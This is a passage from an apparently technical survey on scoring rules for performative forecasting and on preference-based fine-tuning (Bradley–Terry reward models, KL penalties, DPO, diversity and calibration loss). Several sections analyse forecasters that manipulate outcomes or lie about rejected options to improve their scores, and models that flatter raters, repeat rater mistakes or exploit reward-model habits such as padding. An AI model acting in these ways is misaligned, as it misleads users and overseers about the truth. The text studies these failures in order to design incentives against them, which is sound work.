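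*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a fine for misreporting. The opening example fits Chan's "drift" model, in which the event's probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose the chance that an audit catches the forecaster equals the squared difference between her report and 60%. If the fine is as large as the worst possible Brier loss, her best report is 65%. A fine five times as large brings it to 61%, and no finite fine brings it to exactly 60%. Paying her a fixed fee minus any fine, with no accuracy score, would make 60% her best report, because her report would then affect only the fine.

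But the auditor has to know the right answer, which makes the forecaster almost unnecessary. Chan acknowledges this, and says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. His standard of honesty, that the forecaster should report the probability that held before publication, is also debatable. In his other model, confident forecasts make the result less certain, as when voters stay at home. If an event has an initial probability of 90% and she reports 90%, its probability falls to 64%, so an audit that enforced this report would make her mislead her readers. A report of 78% would be accurate after publication.

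### Fitting outcomes without trying to change them

A developer can avoid the incentive by training the model without rewarding it for the forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose she publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, trains the model to match that frequency and repeats. Each round treats the observed frequency as given. In the opening example, a first forecast of 0% leads to forecasts of 30%, 45%, 52.5%, 56% and eventually 60%, where forecast and frequency agree. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this type lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close to them if no trader has much weight.

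This makes forecasts honest but doesn't make them harmless. In the bank example, retraining that starts from a forecast of 50% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts from 70% ends at 90%, so the bank's survival depends on an arbitrary starting point.

On live questions, the policy gradient used in event forecasting would also reward a forecast for outcomes that the forecast itself caused. In the opening example, the average update would therefore push the model towards 100%. Training on past questions removes this pressure, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways it could return. A model might learn to compare possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score, then do the same after deployment, when its reports can affect outcomes. Economic competition could also select for forecasters that manipulate outcomes, because customers prefer the forecaster with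 the best record.

### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak, a forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

The forecaster can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This conditional forecast is right whatever the policymakers do, because it affects cases only through the policy. If it also frightened people into staying at home, publishing it would change the probabilities it describes. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, we can't guarantee that an accurate forecast exists unless its conditions account for all of its influence.

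### Forecasts used to choose actions

Conditional forecasts create another opportunity to manipulate, because people use them to decide what to do. Suppose a doctor can choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B, which works 25% of the time. She asks a forecaster about both and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, she picks A and his expected Brier loss is 0.25. If he says that A works only 20% of the time but is honest about B, she picks B and his expected loss falls to 0.19. She doesn't find out that he lied about A, because she never tries it.

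This example is Othman and Sandholm's, adapted to use treatments. In 2010 they proved that if a scoring rule for a single forecaster treats all outcomes alike, it cannot both make honesty optimal and let the user always take the best action. A rule that favoured good outcomes could escape this result, but someone would have to state how good each outcome is. Boeken and colleagues extend the problem beyond users who simply pick the best-looking action. If the forecast can affect the choice at all, ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward accuracy even for the action the user takes.

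Chen and colleagues proposed randomising the choice of treatment. The doctor might give the apparently better treatment to 90% of patients and the other to 10%, then divide each patient's Brier loss by the probability of the treatment that the patient received. The division cancels the effect of the choice, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of his expected losses on A and B, whichever treatment he recommends. This sum is 0.44 if he is honest and 0.53 if he lies. Randomising alone wouldn't be enough, because without the division he would lose 0.24 on average by being honest and 0.20 by lying.

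This requires the doctor to give some patients a treatment she believes is worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to take it. Making the probability very small doesn't solve the problem, because training then needs enormous amounts of data.

The doctor could also pay the forecaster directly for successful treatments. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy to this payment. If the forecaster earns 1 for a success and up to 0.2 for accuracy, he expects 0.65 from honesty and 0.41 from the lie. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so the doctor needs some idea of that difference in advance. For an AI adviser with wide responsibilities, she would also have to put a value on everything the adviser might affect.

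Their other remedy removes the reward for making the world predictable. It scores the forecaster only on (q − p)², the part of the Brier loss that comes from misreporting. Nobody knows p, but Boeken and colleagues' formula gives an unbiased estimate of this loss from two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, by multiplying the two errors, (q − y₁)(q − y₂). In the opening example, a report of 100% has an expected loss of 0.04 under this method, and the honest 60% has a loss of zero. The method suits a forecast that applies to many similar patients, but not an election, which happens only once. It also gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest about the treatment the doctor rejects.

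### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the ordinary scoring rule and adds a second predictor. Both predictors forecast the result of every action, and each receives its own score minus the other's. Making the outcome more predictable improves both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

Suppose both predictors tell the doctor that treatment A works 20% of the time and B 25%. She picks B, and both score zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 50% for A, and she acts on the more favourable forecast for each treatment, she picks A. The honest predictor's expected Brier loss is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest predictor gains 0.09. Exaggeration also fails, because if both claim that B works 90% of the time, either can correct its own forecast to 25% while the doctor still follows the other's. The one that corrects its forecast then gains 0.42, and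 the other loses the same amount.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where neither predictor gains by changing its report alone), the user takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it. The predictors don't have to be fully honest about rejected actions, although a very large error gives the other predictor a chance to raise its score. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules guarantee the best action and honest forecasts for it, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

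The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has better information than the other about a particular action, it could gain by steering the user towards that action, where its advantage is greatest. Training two copies of the same model gives them similar information, but an error that both copies share doesn't lower either one's score relative to the other's.

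Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose actions with good forecasts. The training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. Models trained with ordinary cross-entropy became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy rose on both measures and the user did better.

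In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster than training that ignored the forecast's influence, but competition between identical predictions was no faster. Hudson suspects this is because differing predictions led the user to try more actions. These results show that the method can work when the developer knows all the true probabilities, which developers don't know when forecasting real events.

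### LawZero's predictor with no stake in outcomes

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a predictor that doesn't try to influence anything. It warns in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers intending it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the technical proposal, which they call Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

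The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the data and a broad set of starting assumptions. The central requirement, called consequence-invariance, is that developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor based on what happens after they deploy its answers. They also may not choose between saved versions by comparing their errors after deployment. Later events can enter the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

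People consult forecasts to decide how to act, so a predictor that ignored its own influence would often be wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it to answer questions such as "If we published 60%, how likely would the event be?" In the opening example, it would answer 0.3 + 0.5q for each possible forecast q. Separate code would then search for a forecast that equals the probability resulting from its publication, and find 60%. If several forecasts match, as with the bank, the code chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can inspect. If none match, it can pick the one with the smallest mismatch. The system still chooses which future to bring about, but the code makes that choice instead of the neural network.

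The safety argument concerns predictors that would cause serious harm by repeatedly underestimating risks in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues derive the bound

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C \times R.$$

Among randomly initialised networks with the same training loss, some share are dangerous predictors. R is the largest value of this share at any level of loss, and C is the most that training can multiply it. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem proves the inequality, but the claim that R and C are both small rests on less formal arguments.

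C seems the harder number to defend. Coordinated deception requires many errors that fit together, so it is plausible that few random networks produce it. But training is designed to find rare networks. Predicting people well requires understanding planning and deceit, and a network that understands them may be closer to using them. Bengio and colleagues reply that without any signal about consequences, training does not directly favour networks that use them. That makes it less likely that training favours such networks by accident, but only experiments on real training runs could show how large C is.

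The proposal also needs data that reveal enough about how the world works and that nobody has selected to steer the predictor. It needs causal laws that hold in the future as in the past, and a training objective that only the posterior minimises. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data pipeline must do but give no algorithm for it, and they haven't yet shown empirically that current training methods can meet their accuracy requirements. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

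Agents built around the predictor do too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of earlier versions of the plan, argues that the plan would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that its methods would fall short in practice and in theory. A safe predictor doesn't answer the objection about alignment failures if its users mainly want to build agents with it. Commercial use would also make consequence-invariance harder to maintain, because customers would keep the forecaster with the best Brier score, which in the opening example is the one that forecasts 100%.

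### Scoring against people's judgements

Nobody will observe whether a suspect who died before trial was guilty, or whether a long report omitted the most important point. Developers can still ask raters and score the model against their answers. Suppose a statement is true with probability 0.3, but raters will say "yes" with probability 0.6. The model's expected Brier loss is 0.24 if it gives a probability of 0.6 and 0.33 if it gives 0.3. The rule is still strictly proper, but it rewards the model for giving the probability that raters will say "yes" rather than the probability that the statement is true.

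If the raters' error rates are known and constant, we can correct for them. Raters who say "yes" to 90% of true statements and 47% of false ones will say "yes" 60% of the time when 30% of statements are true. If r is the model's forecast of their answer, the probability that the statement is true is

$$p = \frac{r - 0.47}{0.90 - 0.47}.$$

With r = 0.6, this gives 0.3. In practice, raters make more mistakes on some questions than others, so one correction won't fit them all. Developers also can't work out the error rates from the raters' answers alone, because a "yes" rate of 60% could just as well come from perfect raters when the true rate is 60%. To tell these cases apart, developers need some questions with reliable answers.

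Mixing a few reliable answers into the training data isn't enough. If experts establish the truth for a random 10% of questions and raters label the rest, the best report in the example is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 57%. Training only on the experts' answers elicits 30% but discards 90% of the labels. Using the experts' answers to estimate the raters' errors keeps more of the data, but only if the errors follow a pattern that can be detected from the sample.

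### A model that reports what people would believe

Two models can give the same answers whenever people judge correctly but differ when people are mistaken, with one reporting the truth and the other reporting what people would believe. If raters are right about 950 of 1,000 questions, the models differ only on the other 50, where the labels favour the model that repeats the raters' mistakes. If those 50 questions are removed, the models score equally, and the trained model's behaviour on harder questions depends on chance or on which habit is easier to learn.

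Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the task of getting a model to report what it has actually worked out as eliciting latent knowledge. More capable models make the task more important, because they will face more questions on which they could be right and their raters wrong. If raters see the model's answer before judging it, the answer can also influence the label, as a published forecast influences an event. (Models can learn to flatter their raters in this way.)

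Bengio and colleagues try to separate truth from opinion in the data. Their pipeline would turn "X" on a web page into "this author wrote X on this date" and reserve plain statements for measurements, proofs and computed results. The model must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why the author wrote X. Users can then pose X as a plain statement to ask whether it is true, separately from asking whether someone would write it.

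Bengio and colleagues expect a network to use facts in its explanations because one fact can explain many separate reports. For example, a compound's toxicity would explain what doctors, manufacturers and newspapers have written about it. This argument is weakest where everyone shares the same misconception and no measurement contradicts it, because the misconception then explains the reports just as well. They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem, since a network might hold information that it never expresses in words.

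### What peer prediction can and cannot repair

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check the truth, by scoring each report on how well it predicts somebody else's. Suppose half of a set of summaries are accurate, and two raters independently judge each one correctly 80% of the time. If the first rater says "accurate", the probability that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first says "inaccurate", that probability is 32%. The scheme turns the first rater's answer into one of these two forecasts and uses the Brier score to compare it with the second rater's answer.

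When he is honest, her expected loss is 0.22 if she is honest too and 0.35 if she reports the opposite of what she thinks. Honesty is an equilibrium, but their loss falls to 0.10 if both always say "accurate" without reading anything.

A common fix rewards raters for how much more often they agree on the same summary than on different summaries. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same summary and 50% on different ones, so each earns 0.18. Raters who always say "accurate" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they no longer earn anything.

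Peer prediction can still reward raters for judging the wrong thing. Suppose half the summaries are well written, regardless of accuracy, and each of two raters recognises good writing 95% of the time. If both raters call the summaries they think are well written "accurate", they agree on the same summary 90.5% of the time and earn 0.405, more than twice the reward for honest work. Peer prediction can discourage carelessness and individual lies, but it depends on the truth being the main reason honest reports agree. Language models with similar training data are poorly suited as peers because they may agree on the same false answer.

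Another variant asks people to predict what others will say and picks the answer that turns out more popular than predicted. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% of people to agree, while those who say Canberra know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to say Sydney. On average, people predict 82% for Sydney and 18% for Canberra. Canberra's actual share is 40%, so the method picks it. The method can overrule a majority when a minority knows both the right answer and why others get it wrong. But if raters honestly say "yes" 60% of the time to something that is true 30% of the time, and none of them recognises the mistake, their predictions of each other's answers will also be about 60%, and the method won't correct the error.

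## Preference-based fine-tuning for open-ended output

Writing a condolence letter has no right answer, so a scoring rule has no outcome to compare the letter with. Developers instead ask people what they prefer. This differs from a question whose answer exists but may never be known, such as whether a suspect who died before trial was guilty.

Developers could pay people to write good letters and train on those with cross-entropy, but this requires skilled writers, and the model also learns to imitate their weaknesses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes but write code like the rare expert. Developers could instead ask people to grade drafts from 1 to 10, but raters use the scale differently. *Tournament Style RL* reports that a computer's absolute scores for subjective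 work are also noisy and unreliable. A rater can say which of two letters is better without using a scale or being able to write either one.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual procedure starts with a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. It writes two answers to each of many prompts, and raters pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that

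$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings predict the result of a game from the gap between two players in much the same way.

Suppose a model writes condolence letters in three acceptable styles, plain, warm and formal, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters choose between them in the same ratios, so they prefer plain to warm 62.5% of the time (5 to 3), plain to formal 71% and warm to formal 60%. Rewards of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reproduce all three percentages. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. The constant added could also differ from prompt to prompt, so an answer with a reward of 3 isn't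 necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 2.

The loss for each comparison, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), is the log score applied to a forecast of the rater's choice. Since the log score is strictly proper, the average loss for plain and warm letters is lowest when the gap between their rewards is 0.51, which gives the correct forecast of 62.5%.

Propriety covers this forecast and not the quality of the letter. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal letters 60% of the time, an ideal reward model forecasts 60%, and length earns a reward. (Models can exploit such habits through padding or flattery, and training too hard against a reward model can make the text worse.)

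The Bradley–Terry model may also have the wrong form. It gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences. If raters preferred plain to warm, warm to formal and formal to plain, each by two to one, the best fit would give all three styles the same reward and predict 50% for every pair. If raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, so the gap can grow without limit. The theoretical analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a single solution.

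### Reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning then uses this reward in the penalised objective introduced earlier:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

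The optimum has the form given earlier, here with the rescaling factor Z written out:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

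The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so no other policy does as well.

Nobody can compute Z for real texts, because it is a sum over everything the model could write. Developers instead use policy gradients and estimate the KL penalty from sampled texts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this is easy to get wrong. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) for each sample. Subtracting it from the reward, as early work with PPO did, gives the right gradient on average. If developers put it directly in the loss and differentiate it, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise.

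GRPO differentiates another estimate, whose gradient isn't that of the intended penalty either. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues note that GRPO may have accidentally penalised the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, versions with the correct gradient performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

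### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the expression for the reward in the proof above. The term β log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

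$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

A language model can compute every probability on the right-hand side. Developers can therefore treat the formula as a forecast of the rater's choice and train the policy directly, using the log score on a fixed set of comparisons.

In the example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of a plain letter from 0.5 to 0.78 and lowers that of a warm one from 0.3 to 0.17. The two log ratios differ by 1.02. Multiplying this by β gives 0.51, which corresponds to a prediction that 62.5% of raters prefer plain to warm, the same as the separate reward model's prediction.

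Each update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

With unlimited data, DPO has the same optimum as the longer procedure of fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. In practice, most pairs of texts get only one judgement, so the preference looks unanimous. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the rejected text's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The policy doesn't go that far because training ends early and the network can't adjust each text independently.

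### Evidence that preferences improve open-ended writing

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or improved on PPO for summaries and single-turn dialogue. Both methods learn from preferences, so this comparison doesn't show whether using preferences helps in the first place. The classic evidence that it does is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, in which human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The smaller model had also learned from written demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to preferences alone.

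Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide newer evidence from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. A language model judging short stories preferred those from the fully trained reasoning and chat models to the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining won only about half the time, so the improvement came mainly from the stages they had skipped, which were training on demonstrations and preferences. However, the pretrained model is easy to beat because it hasn't been trained to follow requests, and human readers might have preferred the fully trained models' stories less often than the judge did.

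### Why the optimum loses diversity

The table shows what happens to the three letter styles. The last column gives the chance that a rater prefers the trained model's letter to the original model's, counted as 50% when both letters are in the same style.

| β | Plain | Warm | Formal | Rater prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 53% |
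| 0.5 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 58% |

The raters liked all three styles and only mildly preferred plain letters. With β = 0.5, training cubes the original 5 to 3 ratio of plain to warm letters, because the reference model contributes one factor of 5/3 and the raters' preferences contribute 1/β = 2 more. The chance that a batch of ten letters contains no formal one rises from 11% before training to 60% after it.

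With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the eleventh power, and two of the styles nearly disappear for a gain of eight percentage points in preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe two reasons the optimum lacks variety, even with perfect data and unlimited computing. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value they call common, if two texts are otherwise equally likely, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Second, when two texts have equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the reference model, so a good but rare style stays rare at any β.

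They also argue that reversing the order of the KL divergence does not solve the problem, because β and the size of the rewards matter more than the order. Their formula for the reversed penalty gives a less extreme result in this example, though. With β = 0.1, the optimum is 93% plain, 5% warm and 2% formal, which keeps some variety but is still far from the raters' ratios.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to reward maximisation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every text the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. The theorem holds even when a formal letter has a probability of 0.004%, but a user would then have to request about 24,000 letters to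 expect one formal one. The table shows that the penalty does resist concentration, but Slocum and colleagues fault it for using one number, β, to control two things at once.

### Two ways to change the optimum

The KL penalty is equivalent to a bonus for the policy's entropy (how spread out its outputs are) plus a penalty for writing what the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy bonus its own weight, α, and leave β on the other part. The optimum becomes

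$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the three styles get 52%, 29% and 19%, close to the ratios in which raters choose them. Slocum and colleagues describe training with α = 1 as a proper scoring rule weighted by the reference model, because the model then does best when it matches people's preferences instead of exaggerating them.

In practice, they got the best results with α between β and 1. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and compared their method with training with DPO and raising the sampling temperature afterwards. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. A higher temperature makes an odd token more likely at every step, and a few odd tokens can ruin a long text. When asked for a two-sentence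 story about a doctor, the DPO model twice wrote about a "Dr. Amelia" with an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The model trained with the new method wrote readable stories with different doctors and relatives.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

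$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor. If all three letter styles pass the threshold, each ends up with a probability of one third. That suits a user who wants ten different drafts. Matching the raters' ratios makes more sense if the output should reflect public opinion.

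Qwen3-1.7B was trained on open-ended questions with each method and scored by a reward model not used in training. It scored 1.45 or 1.60 with MARA, depending on the order of the KL penalty, and 1.32 with GRPO. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, and 3.96 with GRPO. These averages have standard errors of about 0.25, so on this measure GRPO caused no detectable loss of diversity for MARA to repair. A measure of diversity based on meaning fell with both methods.

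MARA also relies more on the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives a bizarre text a high score, the usual penalty would still discourage that text, because the reference model gives it a very low probability. MARA gives it the same target probability as any other high-scoring answer.

Some sharpening may be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. If plain letters really are better and 37.5% of raters simply misjudge them, a model that writes a warm letter 30% of the time is reproducing the raters' mistakes. Sharpening the model toward plain letters then works like a majority vote. But it is impossible to tell from the comparisons alone whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or taste.

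### At which stage variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Olmo 3's reasoning model lost 62% of the pretrained model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The chat model lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning, another 23% in DPO and another 5% in reinforcement learning. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

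Preference training therefore explains only part of the lost variety. The fine-tuning loss was cross-entropy, which doesn't favour the most common answer. But cross-entropy is a strictly proper score, so it rewards matching the training data even when that data is narrow, and the reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The chat model started from the reasoning model's fine-tuned version, trained on data from more sources, and recovered some of the variety, so later training can partly reverse the narrowing.

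The loss of diversity is easy to miss because the trained model tells much the same story in different words. On story prompts, the reasoning model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. By another measure, 16 stories from the pretrained model were equivalent to 6.9 different stories, compared with 2.6 for the trained model.

### Calibration after preference training

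The same sharpening affects the probabilities a model gives to factual answers. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the optimum with β = 0.1 gave 91% probability to an answer that was right half the time.

The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covered all of GPT-4's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning, and the model is now several generations old.

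Slocum and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They trained copies of one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and with their own method, then measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made calibration clearly worse than in the starting model. As they strengthened the entropy bonus, calibration returned to the starting model's level and then surpassed it, while accuracy stayed about the same. A bonus slightly stronger than DPO's improved both accuracy and calibration over DPO.

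If fine-tuning has only sharpened the answer probabilities uniformly, developers can undo this for one-letter answers by raising the temperature, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. This works less well when raters prefer wrong answers, such as popular misconceptions, because training then moves probability to those answers and changing the temperature can't reverse the shift.

### One reward for people who disagree

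The training data for a reward model normally doesn't identify who made each comparison, so the model has to combine the preferences of people with different tastes into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the learned reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

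One of their examples is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to 80% of users, while including it is worth 20 points to the other 20%. On average, including it is worth 4 points and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But the comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, so 80% of them favour leaving it out. If both answers were equally likely before training, a policy trained with β = 0.1 mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

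Grades on a shared scale would have avoided this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's actual utilities by least squares recovers the average utility even when context is hidden. Comparisons are easier to collect, partly because they don't record how strongly people prefer one output to another.

Borda count can also reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of raters rank three drafts X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y loses to X but always beats Z, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for X, and it gets the highest reward. This result is defensible, since nobody ranks Y last. But X would have won if Z had not been among the drafts, so the choice of drafts affects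 which answer the model learns to prefer.

The 60% could make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average to 40%. The log score trains the reward model to predict the raters' answers accurately, but it gives the raters no incentive to answer honestly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. An answer that everybody finds acceptable and one that half of raters love and half hate may have the same average score, but the second has a much wider spread. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the model detected the conflict even though the data didn't label it. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide spread also made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions.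 The distribution shows where raters disagree, but developers still have to decide whose views should count.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model might favour the majority's view by default and still argue for another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this ability survives post-training. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained models towards one side and, in separate runs, towards the other. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama-3.1.

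With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics left out of training. We would expect a one-sided default from the formula for the optimum. But under all three training methods, the models also became steadily worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. The decline was larger with a weaker KL penalty. The training prompts never asked for the opposing view, so the objective doesn't require this decline, which is a side effect of how the network generalises.

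The models mostly seemed unable to comply rather than unwilling. When they failed to follow the instruction, they usually also failed to identify which option expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost both abilities and trained them briefly to identify the right option. The models then succeeded at both tasks more than 90% of the time and largely kept their trained default. Part of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The models also kept some ability in free writing for longer, and could sometimes argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the option that expressed it.

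This training was deliberately one-sided, so it doesn't show how much deployed models have lost. But it suggests that testing a model's default opinions isn't enough, because two models with the same defaults may differ in how well they serve a user who disagrees.

Dierking and colleagues propose setting the default with a target that specifies how often each view should appear. They extend the usual objective with a penalty for departing from this target, and prove that, at the optimum, the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that preference training gave them. If the target for the letters were one third for each style, the model would write formal letters more often but would still favour the ones that raters like best.

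In practice, a language model judges which view each answer expresses, and the penalty applies to the mix of views over many prompts. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training moved the answers on one value towards the rewarded side and brought the mix on another closer to its target. A model could meet a target of 50% individualist answers by always siding with the individual in questions about work and with the group in questions about home. Dierking and colleagues consider a target for the overall mix more natural than varying the answer each time someone repeats a question. However, a user who asks only about work might hear only one side.

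## Verifiable rewards for problem-solving

People can disagree about which of two condolence letters is better, but checking whether 12 × 11 ÷ 2 is 66 doesn't require a rater. When a problem has a checkable answer, developers can drop the reward model and have a program compare the model's answer with a key. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3.

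### One problem through the training loop

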